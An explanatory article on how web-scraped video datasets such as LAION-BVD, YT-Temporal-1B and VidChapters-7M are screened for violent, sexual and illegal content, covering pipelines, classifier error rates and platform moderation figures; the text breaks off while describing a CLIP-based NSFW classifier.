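# Screening web-scraped video datasets for violent, sexual and illegal content before AI training

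## How video datasets are collected and what screening has to do

A web-scraped video dataset is a collection of videos, or links to videos, that programs gather from public websites. Companies and research groups use these datasets to train AI models that describe, search or generate video. Most of the footage comes from YouTube. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced 104 public video datasets to their origins and found that YouTube supplied nearly a million hours, while the next most common sources each supplied less than 100,000.

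Almost anyone can upload a video to these sites, and some people upload pornography, footage of killings, hate speech or recordings of crimes. Screening means checking the material for such content to remove or label it before training. People do a small part of this work and programs do the rest. The usual program is a classifier, which scores an item (a video, picture or piece of text) on how well it fits a category such as "sexual".

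### From web links to captioned clips

Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) followed the usual order of work to build the largest public video collection, described in *LAION-BVD*. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted a total of 4.7 billion candidate links from all releases up to March 2024. They kept the 1.3 billion links to YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion. They then tried to download 130 million of the videos using 2,000 virtual servers and got 80 million, totalling 13.5 million hours.

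A whole video is an awkward training example because it may contain dozens of unrelated scenes, so the team split videos into clips. They drew a random 2.4 million videos, dropped those shorter than ten seconds or longer than half an hour, and used software to cut the rest wherever it detected an abrupt change in the picture. After discarding segments in which nothing moved, they had 55 million clips averaging 11 seconds.

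Most training methods also need text to go with the pictures. For each clip, the team took up to 32 evenly spaced frames (still pictures) and had a small vision-language model, which takes in pictures and produces text, describe them in 20 words or fewer. Other builders use the speech in the videos. Yang, Nagrani and colleagues (2023) ran speech recognition on 817,000 YouTube videos for *VidChapters-7M* and obtained transcripts for 97.3% of them.

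Builders then release the dataset as links, files or both. Anyone can get the LAION-BVD links and the captioned subsets, and research institutions that accept the terms of use can also download the full videos. The release format matters for screening because if YouTube later takes a video down, the link stops working for new users, but copies that people have already made stay in use.

*HumanNet* (2026), a collection of a million hours of human activity, adds general web search, existing datasets and the builders' own recordings to the scraped material, and removes near-identical copies. Many builders filter heavily at this stage, though mostly for quality. *CI-VID* (2025), for example, describes a set of YouTube clips in which the filters removed more than 80% of the material, some of it because text covered more than a tenth of the picture. A sharp, steady recording of an assault can pass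 these quality filters, so a high discard rate is not evidence that a dataset was screened for violent, sexual or illegal content.

### The quantity

The table gives a few figures from Hochlehnert and colleagues' comparison of their dataset with earlier public ones. The last column assumes one person who watches at normal speed for 2,000 hours a year.

| Dataset | Source videos | Clips | Hours | Working years to watch |
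|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | 7,200 | 10,000 | 40 | 0.02 (one week) |
| WebVid10M | 10.7 million | 10.7 million | 52,000 | 26 |
| HowTo100M | 1.2 million | 136 million | 134,500 | 67 |
| Panda-70M | 3.8 million | 70.7 million | 167,000 | 84 |
| HD-VILA-100M | 3.3 million | 103 million | 371,500 | 186 |
| InternVid | 7.1 million | 234 million | 760,300 | 380 |
| LAION-BVD, all downloads | 80 million | 1.8 billion (estimate) | 13.5 million | 6,750 |

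People can check small collections by hand. For *SurgAtlas*, Bellos, Hardin and colleagues (2026) collected 15,291 YouTube videos of surgical operations, 2,391 hours in all. Two automatic steps narrowed down the candidates, and 17 people then verified what the videos showed. Checking InternVid as carefully would take hundreds of people a year. In practice, people look at very little of a large dataset. The LAION-BVD team, for example, inspected 134 of its 55 million clips to check the captions.

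### Where screening can happen

The hosting platform does the first screening. Google removed more than 20.7 million YouTube videos in the second half of 2025 for breaking the site's rules, so dataset builders can no longer download them from their links. Some builders rely on the platform's screening alone. Hochlehnert and colleagues, for example, added no safety filter of their own when they collected their links.

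Dataset builders can also select videos by channel, excluding some channels and seeking out others. Bellos and colleagues, for example, searched the channels of university surgery departments and professional societies. YouTube also acts on whole channels: when it terminates one, it takes down all of the channel's videos. A single decision about a channel can apply to thousands of videos, including the occasional one for which it is wrong.

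Metadata means the title, description, tags and any age restriction. Checking it takes little time or computing, because the builder can do it before downloading the video. However, uploaders write most of it themselves, and a person who wants to get a prohibited video past a moderator will choose a harmless title.

Checking the pictures takes far more computation. A ten-minute video at 25 frames a second has 15,000 frames, so builders usually classify a few keyframes, each representing a stretch of the video. Eight evenly spaced frames from that video are about 75 seconds apart, so a five-second scene will usually fall between two of them. The gaps are smaller if builders check the video after cutting it into clips. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), the technical report on a video generator, describes a vision-language model that tags every clip for several properties, including "nsfw" (not safe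 for work, a loose label that mostly means nudity and sexual content).

Transcripts capture harmful speech that the images don't show, such as threats, slurs or instructions for making a weapon. They are useless for silent videos and unreliable where speech recognition fails.

The last point is manual review, in which people inspect either a random sample or the items a classifier has flagged. Even human reviewers may watch only part of a video. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), which compared the two on 1,500 social media videos, the professional reviewers watched only the first 60 seconds of longer videos.

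At any stage, a builder can remove, label or keep a flagged item. Removal is the usual choice for a video generator, and the Motif-Video pipeline discards NSFW clips before any other selection. Yang and colleagues ran classifiers on the frames, chapter titles and transcripts, then labeled the flagged videos instead of deleting them so that other researchers could study the problem. A label protects later users only if they act on it. A builder may also keep an item after deciding that the flag is wrong or that the dataset needs the flagged material.

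### What counts as unwanted

Words such as "unsafe", "harmful" and "inappropriate" merge at least five things that call for different treatment.

Dataset builders have to exclude illegal material. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is a crime to possess in most countries. A builder who downloads it may therefore be in legal trouble before screening starts and, unlike with other categories, cannot keep examples for testing a classifier.

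Sexual material varies widely, and most of it is lawful for adults. YouTube bars hardcore pornography whatever the context, but it may allow brief nudity in a filmed stage play. Violent footage also varies, from real deaths to films, games and hunting, and the picture alone may not show which of these it is. YouTube is less likely to make an exception for footage of a fatal injury when an average viewer could not tell whether it was acted.

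Hateful content is largely in the words. A frame from a racist speech may show only a man at a desk. The transcript can also mislead, because a critic who quotes a call for violence repeats its words.

Material unsuitable for children is often lawful and harmless to adults. YouTube age-restricts much of it, which hides it from anyone who is under 18 or not signed in. Builders of general-purpose datasets have to decide whether to remove videos because they are age-restricted. Advertisers have different concerns. *AI vs. Human Moderators* lists children's content itself as a risk category because alcohol brands and drug companies do not want their advertisements next to it.

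#### Surgery

Surgical footage shows blood, open wounds and sometimes nudity. YouTube is more likely to leave it up if the video includes details about the type of surgery and the reason for it, and less likely if the uploader promises in the title to "gross out" the viewer. The frames can be identical in both cases, so a classifier that receives only frames cannot tell the two videos apart.

Bellos and colleagues used YouTube's age restriction as a reason to keep videos, although it is usually a reason to exclude them. YouTube routinely age-restricts real footage from operating theatres, so they treated the restriction as evidence that a video was authentic. This is sensible for a model meant to assist surgeons, but the builder of a children's video generator would use the same flag to exclude the same videos.

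#### War reporting

Under YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies*, graphic footage from war zones may stay up, sometimes with an age restriction, if the uploader provides enough context. For graphic violence, YouTube generally expects that context in the video's images or audio.

YouTube judges the whole video, but the model trains on clips of a few seconds. When software cuts a news report at every change of scene, the reporter's explanation can end up in one clip and the dead bodies in the next. The second clip then comes from a video that passed moderation but lacks the context that led YouTube to allow it.

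Removing all such footage also has a drawback. Human Rights Watch's *Social Media Platforms Remove War Crimes Evidence* (2020) criticizes platforms for taking down violent material in a way that prevents investigators from using it. Some investigators use classifiers to find such material. *Objects of violence* (2020) describes a researcher who had spent three weeks collecting 37 relevant YouTube videos about a battle in Ukraine. A tool then ranked about 600 videos by the share of frames in which a classifier had detected a tank, and the same researcher took less than 20 minutes to find two important videos that the manual search had missed.

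Builders of text datasets have met the same problem. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) uses three labels instead of two for web pages: safe, topical (about a harmful subject) and toxic. Even so, most of the pages its classifier wrongly flagged as toxic were reporting on harm. A third label helps builders separate war reporting from toxic content only when the classifier can tell them apart.

### Measuring the errors

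Prevalence is the share of unsafe items in a collection before screening, and it depends on how items are counted. Google's *Transparency Report* gives a Violative View Rate for YouTube, which estimates the percentage of views that went to rule-breaking videos. Google calculates it by taking a sample of views and sending the videos to reviewers. A video with a million views counts a million times as much in that rate as a video with one view, whereas a dataset builder may well count each video once. Prevalence also depends on whether the items are videos or clips. LAION-BVD has about 23 clips per source video, so if 1% of the videos were unsafe and each unsafe video contained a single unsafe clip, only about 0.04% of the clips would be unsafe.

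The measured share of unsafe content also depends on how "unsafe" is defined. YouTube's Violative View Rate rose slightly when the company tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, a change that could raise the rate even if uploads stayed the same. The choice of classifier can make a much larger difference. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) worked with 7.94 million computer-generated training images. One classifier marked 1.2% of them as unsafe, but at least one of four classifiers flagged 14.7%. A figure such as "1% unsafe" therefore means little unless the classifier is named.

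When a classifier does the judging, it gives each item a score, and the builder must choose the threshold above which an item counts as unsafe. The screening can then mistakenly pass an unsafe item (a false negative) or flag a safe one (a false positive).

Four rates describe the result:

- recall, the share of the unsafe items that the screening catches;
- the false positive rate, the share of the safe items that it flags;
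- precision, the share of the flagged items that are in fact unsafe;
- the residual rate, the share of unsafe items in what is left after screening.

For example, a dataset of 10 million videos with a prevalence of 1% contains 100,000 unsafe videos and 9.9 million safe ones. If a filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, and the builder removes everything it flags, 90,000 unsafe videos are removed and 10,000 remain. The builder also loses 198,000 safe videos, which is 2% of the 9.9 million. Precision is 90,000 divided by the 288,000 videos removed, or about 31%. The cleaned dataset has 9,712,000 videos, 10,000 of them unsafe, so the residual rate is about 0.10%.

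A filter that sounds accurate has thus removed more than two safe videos for every unsafe one, because safe videos outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1 and even a small percentage of them is a large number. Precision is lower for rarer content, and at a prevalence of 0.1% the same filter would have a precision of only about 4%. Sending the flagged videos to human reviewers would recover many of the safe ones, but reviewing 288,000 videos of average LAION-BVD length (ten minutes) would take one person about 24 working years.

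The denominator of a published error rate matters for the same reason. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) uses the term precision for its finding that less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram was removed by mistake. That is a share of everything people posted, rather than of the content removed. By that measure, the filter in the example has an error rate of about 2%, although 69% of the videos it removed were safe.

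Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row of this table repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same classifier.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Unsafe videos missed | Safe videos removed | Precision | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.3% | 30,000 | 29,700 | 70% | 0.30% |
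| Medium | 90% | 2% | 10,000 | 198,000 | 31% | 0.10% |
| Low | 97% | 8% | 3,000 | 792,000 | 11% | 0.03% |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low catches 7,000 more unsafe videos but also removes 594,000 more safe ones. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the category. Many builders would not accept it to remove a few seconds of nudity, but they surely would to remove CSAM. Combining classifiers has a similar effect to lowering the threshold. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which covers text for language models, describes scoring each document with two classifiers and keeping the higher score, so a high score from either one is enough to flag the document.

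Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because people can check a sample of the flagged videos, but recall is harder because it also depends on the unsafe videos the filter missed. Suppose the collection in the example really contained 180,000 unsafe videos, and the filter flagged the same 90,000 of them and the same 198,000 safe ones. Precision would still be 31%, but recall would be 50% and the residual rate about 0.93%. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to look at videos the filter passed, and a random thousand of those would contain about one unsafe video in the original example and about nine in this one. Builders often quote a recall figure from a labelled test set, which is informative only as far as the scraped videos resemble the test videos.

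## LAION-BVD: relying on the platforms' own moderation

Hochlehnert and colleagues published none of these rates for LAION-BVD, because they left the screening to the platforms. The one reason they give is that YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion already moderate for harmful and unsafe content. They released the dataset in August 2026 with LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets for AI research.

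YouTube supplied 97.1% of the 80 million downloaded videos, Dailymotion 2.0% and Vimeo 0.9%. The argument is therefore mostly about YouTube, but the two smaller platforms have their own rules and moderators and account for about 2.3 million videos. Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues give the total length as 10 million hours on the project's web page, *LAION Big Video Dataset*, which matches the first version of the paper. The paper's current version gives 13.5 million hours for the same number of videos.

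### What the team checked

The LAION-BVD team used automatic filters to select videos by length and movement, and another to keep black frames out of a collection of 300 million still images. None of these filters checks for violent, sexual or illegal content.

People looked at the material in two audits. In the first, they compared 134 clips with their automatic captions and found 106 captions accurate, 25 with a minor error and three that seriously misrepresented the clip. In the second, they checked 134 descriptions of sound and found 106 accurate, 20 with a minor error and eight with a major one. Both audits measured the accuracy of the captions, so a clip showing an assault would have counted as a success if its caption described it correctly.

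Even if a safety audit of this size had found nothing unsafe in 134 randomly chosen clips, the true share of unsafe clips could still have been as high as 2.2% (at the usual 95% confidence level), or 1.2 million of the 55 million clips. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require finding nothing unsafe in about 3,000 random clips. At an average of 11 seconds each, those take just over nine hours to watch, so one person could have made a first rough estimate of how common unsafe clips were in a day or two.

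Users could also search the captions for words such as "gun" or "blood", which takes much less computation than classifying the footage. However, 17 of the 28 captions with errors in the first audit described the wrong action. Such errors could cause a caption search to miss violence, because often only the action distinguishes a fight from a dance.

In their limitations section, Hochlehnert and colleagues acknowledge that they did only "minimal filtering" and warn that the dataset may contain biases, stereotypes and uneven coverage of languages, regions and topics despite the platforms' moderation. They do not mention violent, sexual or illegal material in that section. In the post announcing the release, they repeat the warning about bias and ask users to respect copyright, the law and the platforms' terms. LAION went further with its earlier image dataset, LAION-5B, by including an estimated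 probability that each image was NSFW. It does not mention such a score in its descriptions of the LAION-BVD files.

### Who can get the files

Besides the links, LAION's *Dataset Versions* offers the public the media files of the captioned subsets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. These files include 55 million video clips, 10 million sound clips and 300 million frames.

LAION shares the 80 million full videos only for academic and non-commercial research. According to LAION's *Access BVD-RAW*, applicants state their institution, briefly describe their research and accept the terms of use. Once LAION approves the request, applicants submit a list of the videos they want. GRASS, which provides the storage and transfer system, then copies the video, audio and metadata files to the applicant's storage and may charge up to $2.50 per terabyte.

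These conditions restrict who may use the videos and for what purpose. The license for one of the sound collections, LAION's *BVD-A-1.7M*, also rules out commercial use. The published procedure has no step for removing or labeling videos because of what they show. Researchers have to apply for the full videos, but anyone can download the clips and frames, which are closer to the form in which models train on them. If one of the 2.4 million videos behind the clips contains a murder, that murder could appear in a public clip.

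### What YouTube's figures measure

The best published evidence for relying on YouTube's moderation is its Violative View Rate, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking videos. Google put it at 0.63% to 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 and at 0.08% to 0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. The rate excludes spam, and the later figure is now two years old.

It is tempting to apply this percentage to the dataset. If 0.085% of 80 million videos broke the rules, there would be 68,000 of them. But that calculation works only if rule-breaking videos get as many views on average as other videos. Call the view rate *v*, and let *r* be the average number of views of a rule-breaking video divided by the average for the rest. The share of videos that break the rules is then *v* / (*v* + *r*(1 − *v*)). With *v* at 0.085%, the answer varies enormously with *r*:

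| Average views of rule-breaking videos, compared with the rest | Share of videos that break the rules | Number in a collection of 80 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many | 0.0085% | 6,800 |
| The same | 0.085% | 68,000 |
| A tenth | 0.84% | 675,000 |
| A hundredth | 7.8% | 6.3 million |

YouTube doesn't publish *r*, but when it introduced the view rate, it reported removing 75% of rule-breaking videos before they had ten views (YouTube, 2021). According to older YouTube data, between 64.7% and 80.5% of the videos removed each quarter from late 2017 to late 2019 had no views. These figures suggest a low *r* for the videos YouTube catches, though quick removal is one reason they have so few views.

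Little is known about the videos YouTube misses. Many may be obscure, because a video with five views will almost never turn up in a sample of views and few people could report it. LAION-BVD probably contains fewer of these than YouTube as a whole, because a video's link had to appear on a web page to get into Common Crawl. The lower rows of the table may therefore be too pessimistic for this dataset, but the published figures don't rule them out.

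The view rate also covers only what YouTube prohibits, so a builder who wants no gore at all has to remove the war footage and surgery that YouTube allows. Age restrictions may have kept some of this out of LAION-BVD, since a program normally can't open age-restricted videos without signing in, but Hochlehnert and colleagues do not report how many age-restricted videos the dataset contains.

Differences in local law leave another gap. When Google removes a video for breaking YouTube's rules, it does so worldwide, but it reports restrictions under local law separately. A video that is illegal in one country may therefore remain available in another. The LAION-BVD team downloaded its videos through home internet connections in a residential proxy network, and the locations of those connections would affect which national blocks applied.

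Removal figures are even harder to turn into a rate. Google's *Transparency Center* reports that YouTube removed 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, but it doesn't give the total number of uploads. TikTok, which LAION-BVD does not draw on, publishes both figures. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that TikTok removed 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos that users posted in the second quarter of 2026, or about 0.4%. The share it missed could be larger or smaller. TikTok also restored about 6.3 million videos after appeals, so some removals were false positives.

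Platforms also publish percentages that look like recall. TikTok removed 99.5% of those videos before any user reported them, and in 2021 YouTube credited automatic systems with detecting 94% of rule-breaking content. Both percentages leave out the videos that nobody detected. A platform that found only half of its prohibited videos could still report 99.5% if its own systems found nearly all of that half before users did.

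### Studies of the videos themselves

A direct test would be to have people judge a random sample of YouTube videos, but outsiders find it difficult to draw one. In *Forgetful by Design?*, Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025) ran eleven searches every week for six months through YouTube's API. The number of videos they could retrieve for a given period dropped sharply within 20 to 60 days of publication, although the videos were still on the site. Identical searches also returned different videos at different times. A sample from YouTube's search is therefore a poor basis for estimating how common harmful videos are, especially among the older videos that make up a collection like LAION-BVD.

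An older study, *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019), did include a random group of videos. It investigated "Elsagate" videos, in which uploaders combined popular cartoon characters with violence or sexual hints, often behind a harmless-looking thumbnail. The team found candidates through an online forum about these videos, then added other children's videos, popular videos and videos from a service that supplies random YouTube addresses.

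Two of the researchers and one of 76 students judged each video, and the majority decided. Their labels covered 4,797 videos:

- 1,513 suitable for children aged one to five;
- 929 disturbing, meaning aimed at that age group but containing such things as sexual hints, abusive language or frightening scenes;
- 419 restricted, meaning aimed at older viewers and inappropriate for anyone under 17;
- 1,936 irrelevant, meaning harmless but of no interest to small children.

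Of the 966 labelled videos in the random group, five were disturbing and 67 restricted, or 7.5% together. This is far above YouTube's view rate, but the two figures measure different things. The restricted label covered swearing, alcohol, online gambling and violent games as well as pornography, and YouTube permits much of that. The sample is also small and dates from around 2018. Still, the 7.5% figure illustrates how much material YouTube's rate can leave out when a dataset builder's definition of "unsafe" is broader than the platform's.

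The team then trained a classifier to separate inappropriate videos (disturbing or restricted) from the rest, using titles, tags, thumbnails and statistics such as views and likes, but not the footage itself. The classifier flagged only 0.72% of the 482,000 videos in the full random group, which consisted mostly of videos YouTube recommended alongside the random ones.

That 0.72% is a poor estimate of prevalence. In tests on the labelled videos, 28.1% of which were inappropriate, the classifier had a precision of 82.1% and a recall of 89.0%. If accurate, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7.6% of the appropriate videos. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged ten times as many videos in the full group as it actually flagged in total. It must have performed quite differently on that group, so its recall there is unknown.

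#### How many videos disappeared

On May 10, 2019, Papadamou and colleagues checked which of the labelled videos were no longer online, excluding those YouTube had already age-restricted. By then, 20.5% of the disturbing videos and 2.5% of the restricted ones were gone. YouTube had added an age restriction to 6.9% of the remaining disturbing videos and 1.3% of the remaining restricted ones.

Papadamou and colleagues took this as evidence that YouTube was failing to keep up, but the removal figures include videos that uploaders had deleted. Since 9.65% of the suitable videos had also disappeared, nearly half of the losses among the disturbing videos may have had nothing to do with moderation. The 2.5% is a poor measure of failure, because YouTube's rules allow many restricted videos.

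The 20.5% may also understate YouTube's success, because the researchers could only collect videos that YouTube hadn't already removed. The share of all disturbing uploads that YouTube eventually removed could have been much higher. But a scraper also collects only what is left after the first removals, so the videos that stay online are the problem for someone building a dataset. Most of the disturbing videos in the sample were still online at the check, and the average one had been uploaded 942 days earlier. YouTube has changed its rules and systems since 2019, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to LAION-BVD.

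#### Why thumbnails are a weak check

Papadamou and colleagues also ran Google's image classifier on the thumbnails to detect the SafeSearch categories of adult, racy, violent, medical and spoofed (altered) content. Among the Elsagate-related videos, 60.0% of those with thumbnails flagged as violent were disturbing, and 54.9% of those with thumbnails flagged as adult were restricted. But among the other children's videos, all those with thumbnails flagged as violent were suitable. The researchers checked some of these thumbnails and found mild cartoon violence, such as Tom hitting Jerry.

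The same flag was useful in one group of videos and worthless in another. These percentages also measure only precision, so they do not show how many disturbing videos had a clean thumbnail. That number could be high, because some uploaders choose innocent thumbnails to mislead parents. Titles had a similar weakness. Among the Elsagate-related videos, 82.6% of those with "spiderman" in the title were disturbing, but many harmless cartoons also use the name.

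#### Missed videos with large audiences

Moderation can miss videos even on prominent channels. *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money* (Woods, 2026) describes a Global Disinformation Index report on 100 English-language channels that publish what the organization classifies as hate speech. One channel, with estimated advertising revenue of $2.2 million a year, carried material that may have broken YouTube's rules and German law. It was still online and viewable in Germany in September 2026.

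The organization chose these channels for their content, so the report gives no estimate of how common such material is. Whether the material broke the rules is a matter of judgment. But a channel with that much revenue must have a large audience, and other websites are likely to link to its videos, which makes them easy to pick up in a collection based on web links.

### Copies that outlast a deletion

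LAION released only links for its image datasets. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, it does not host the pictures, and any version containing them must be the work of other people. With LAION-BVD, it has copies of the videos, so when a platform corrects a moderation mistake, the correction does not automatically apply to those copies.

Platforms can moderate a video for as long as they host it, but LAION's copy reflects only the decisions made before the download. If YouTube misses a video of a real killing and deletes it a year after LAION downloads it, a researcher can still request the stored file. If the team cut the video into clips, anyone may be able to download the scene. The newest videos in LAION-BVD date from early 2024, so most of the videos that YouTube removed in the second half of 2025 were probably too new to be included, but any that LAION had already copied would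 have stayed in its collection.

Changes to a platform's rules don't affect existing copies of its videos. When YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in 2025, it could remove old videos that had been acceptable before, but not copies that others had already downloaded. Those copies also remain if an uploader deletes a video for personal reasons, for example because it shows a child or a former partner.

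LAION could reduce the problem by regularly checking whether each video is still online, since it has an identifier for every one. Papadamou and colleagues did this for their labelled videos through YouTube's interface. Their results suggest that the method would be a crude safety filter, because deleting every missing video would have removed a fifth of the disturbing ones and about a tenth of the suitable ones. It would, however, respect platforms' and uploaders' decisions to remove videos without anyone needing to know the reasons. LAION's instructions for requesting raw videos include no such check, and a check would not remove copies that researchers had already received.

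Storing copies of the videos lets research groups train on the same material and check each other's results. About 40% of the LAION-BVD team's download attempts failed, so a dataset of links alone shrinks over time, and two groups that download it in different years will train on different videos.

### The case for light filtering

Hochlehnert and colleagues argue that a small number of mostly American companies control the large video datasets and the models trained on them, which prevents other researchers from checking the companies' results. They list safety analysis among the intended uses of LAION-BVD. Outsiders can't measure what share of a private dataset is still harmful after screening, but anyone with enough computing power can run a classifier on the public LAION-BVD clips and publish the results.

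An unfiltered collection is also useful for studying filters. If the builders delete everything that a classifier flags, nobody can later check how much of it was war reporting or surgery, or apply a better classifier to the original material. Different users also need different filters. These are reasons not to delete material, but a builder can still label it, as Yang and colleagues did with VidChapters-7M. A safety score for every clip would have left the collection intact and spared each user from screening it again. None of this justifies keeping material that is illegal to possess.

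The team also has evidence that lightly filtered data can produce good models. It trained ViCLIP, a model that learns to match videos with text, on 10 million LAION-BVD clips and compared it with a version trained on 10 million heavily filtered clips from InternVid. It tested both on three datasets for recognizing human actions and two for matching videos with descriptions. The LAION-BVD model averaged 61.3, and the InternVid model averaged 58.0.

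InternVid improved its published results by averaging the trained model's weights with those of the starting model. When Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for both models, the scores rose to 62.3 and 60.2, and the lead shrank to 2.1 points. This comparison is fairer but still imperfect, because the team used an equal mix for the InternVid model and the best of five mixes for its own.

After the averaging, the InternVid model was slightly better on two of the three action tests, and most of the LAION-BVD model's lead came from matching videos with text. Better captions could explain part of that lead, because the model that captioned the LAION-BVD clips didn't exist when InternVid came out in 2023. The result therefore can't be credited to light filtering alone.

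The comparison has no bearing on safety. ViCLIP learns from pairs of clips and captions, and an accurately captioned beating is as useful for training as an accurately captioned tennis match. The tests measure whether the model recognizes actions and finds the right description, so it could score well after training on thousands of violent clips. The comparison also does not show that a safety filter would make the model worse. Testing that would require training one model on a set of clips and another on the same set without the unsafe ones. Because ViCLIP does not generate video, these tests could not have produced pornographic output even if the training data contained a large amount of pornography.

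## Three datasets from one pool of YouTube videos, screened in three ways

Some earlier builders added their own safety checks to YouTube's moderation. Three research datasets from 2022 and 2023 are useful to compare because their builders started from similar videos but screened different things. YT-Temporal-1B was screened by whole channel, VidChapters-7M by the pictures and words of each video, and YTD-18M by the words in each one-minute segment. The datasets are old now, but builders still have the same options, and one of the classifiers is still available.

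### Where the videos came from

The shared source is YT-Temporal-180M, a 2021 dataset of about six million YouTube videos. Its builders found most of them by starting with the channels in two older datasets, including the how-to collection HowTo100M, and following links from channel to channel.

To build YT-Temporal-1B for *MERLOT RESERVE*, Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2022) opened the videos in YT-Temporal-180M, except for news and sports, and noted the channels of the videos that YouTube recommended alongside them. These 2 million channels had 200 million videos, of which they kept 20 million. For VidChapters-7M, Yang and colleagues got a list of 92 million videos from the YT-Temporal-180M team, who had also collected it through YouTube's recommendations. They kept the 817,076 videos (0.9%) that uploaders had divided into titled chapters.

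The origin of YTD-18M is less clear. *CHAMPAGNE* (Han, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) reports following the filtering strategy of the two YT-Temporal papers and obtaining 20 million videos. YT-Temporal-1B has the same number of videos, and three of the researchers worked on both projects. The two sets of videos probably overlap, but the paper does not say that they are the same.

| Dataset | Size | Material used for the safety check | Unit judged | Treatment of flagged items |
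|---|---|---|---|---|
| YT-Temporal-1B | 20 million videos | Video titles | Channel | Removed |
| VidChapters-7M | 817,076 videos | Frames, chapter titles, transcripts | Video | Labelled and kept |
| YTD-18M | 18 million segments | Transcripts | One-minute segment | Removed |

### YT-Temporal-1B: judging channels by their video titles

Zellers and colleagues wanted varied videos in which people talk about what is on the screen, and most of their filtering served that aim. They included a safety question in the same procedure, which had three steps:

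1. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to answer questions about 2,000 videos. The workers gave the genre and the role of English speech, then ticked whichever of five statements were true. Four of these were about matters such as the variety of objects or whether the video was a slideshow. The other was that the video contained racist or sexist content.
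2. They trained a language model called T5 to predict these answers from five video titles from the same channel. They assumed that every video on a channel deserved the same rating as the one the workers had seen, which let them make 84,000 training examples out of 2,000 ratings.
3. For each channel with at least five videos, they drew eight random sets of five titles and ran the model on each set. They dropped channels on which at least a quarter of the videos were probably slideshows, or probably lacked relevant English speech. They also dropped any channel that was likely to have racist or sexist content.

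According to the paper, workers also marked explicit content, but the published questionnaire has no item on nudity, sex or violence. A channel of street fights with English commentary could therefore pass the screening. It might even contribute many videos, because the team downloaded more from channels with a variety of actions, up to 500 per channel.

#### What a channel-level decision gains

The main advantage of screening whole channels is scale. The team had one rated video for every 100,000 candidates, but could still decide on nearly every channel without downloading any footage. A language model can read 40 titles very quickly, and the result applies to the whole channel.

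A channel also provides context that a single video lacks. A racist video may have a neutral title like "My thoughts on the news", which a check of individual titles would pass. If the channel's other titles contain slurs, a channel-level check can remove the video along with the rest of the channel.

#### What it misses

The assumption that all videos on a channel are alike is wrong for many channels. Suppose a channel has 500 videos and ten of them are racist. Eight random sets of five titles have about a 44% chance of including none of the ten. Even if one is included, the screening catches it only if its title is recognizably racist and the model flags it. A channel that passes can contribute hundreds of videos to the dataset.

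The assumption can also cause false positives. One sexist video in the rated sample would mark every title on its channel as sexist, even those of harmless videos. A model that reads only titles may also mistake a channel about racism for a racist channel, much as the web page classifiers mistook reports about harm for harmful content.

Training examples were probably scarce as well. If 1% of the 2,000 rated videos were racist or sexist, the model had to learn the category from about 20 examples. Zellers and colleagues don't report how many channels they dropped for this reason, how many of the eight results it took to drop one, or how often the model was wrong, so the check's recall and precision are unknown.

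#### Filtering by genre and by money

Two other choices affected the dataset's content. About 30% of YT-Temporal-180M was local US news. Zellers and colleagues were concerned that a model would learn from racist coverage of crime, so they left out news videos when they looked for new channels. By their model's estimate, news still made up 11% of the candidates. They also filtered out gaming videos, which would have removed some simulated violence, although they do not give that as a reason.

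To protect privacy, they favored large public channels that earn money from their videos. The hate-speech channels in the Global Disinformation Index report also earned advertising revenue, so channels that earn money don't always follow YouTube's rules, though they may be more careful than others.

A program examined four thumbnails from each remaining video to check that they differed from one another and showed at least one recognizable object. Varied images of a corpse beside a car would pass. The team relied on YouTube to remove anything worse than racist or sexist titles. They wrote that its moderation "might perhaps reduce overtly 'toxic' content", but that YouTube still carried far-right material and that moderation disproportionately removed minority voices.

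### VidChapters-7M: scoring pictures and words

Yang and colleagues checked the videos themselves, using one classifier for sexual content in the pictures and another for toxic language in the chapter titles and transcripts. The picture classifier flagged 5,716 videos (0.70%). The language classifier flagged 355 videos (0.04%) for their chapter titles and 1,368 (0.17%) for their transcripts. Yang and colleagues don't report the overlap, so the total number of flagged videos is between 5,716 and 7,439.

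#### From a frame to a score

The picture classifier uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI that relates images to text. CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers (768 in the version used here). OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. For each batch of images and texts, training adjusts the networks so that an image's numbers become more similar to those of its own text and less similar to those of the other texts. As a result, images with similar content end up with similar numbers, even if their colors and shapes are quite different.

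Those 768 numbers contain a lot of information about what an image shows, so a very small network can learn to sort images by content. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, trained such a network to recognize sexual content. It takes an image's CLIP numbers and returns a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (NSFW).

They needed labelled images to train it, and collected most of them by searching an earlier LAION dataset for images whose CLIP numbers were close to those of certain keywords. They added paintings and anime-style drawings from two other collections. The result was about 682,000 images in five categories:

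- neutral (369,507);
- drawing (39,026);
- porn (207,969);
- hentai, or pornographic drawings (28,134);
- sexy (37,914).

The last three count as NSFW. Collecting images this way takes few resources, but if CLIP matches an image to the wrong keyword, the image enters the training set with the wrong label.

Yang and colleagues applied the classifier to one frame per second. They had already computed the CLIP numbers for their own models, so the extra work was small. They then averaged the scores over the whole video:

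video score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

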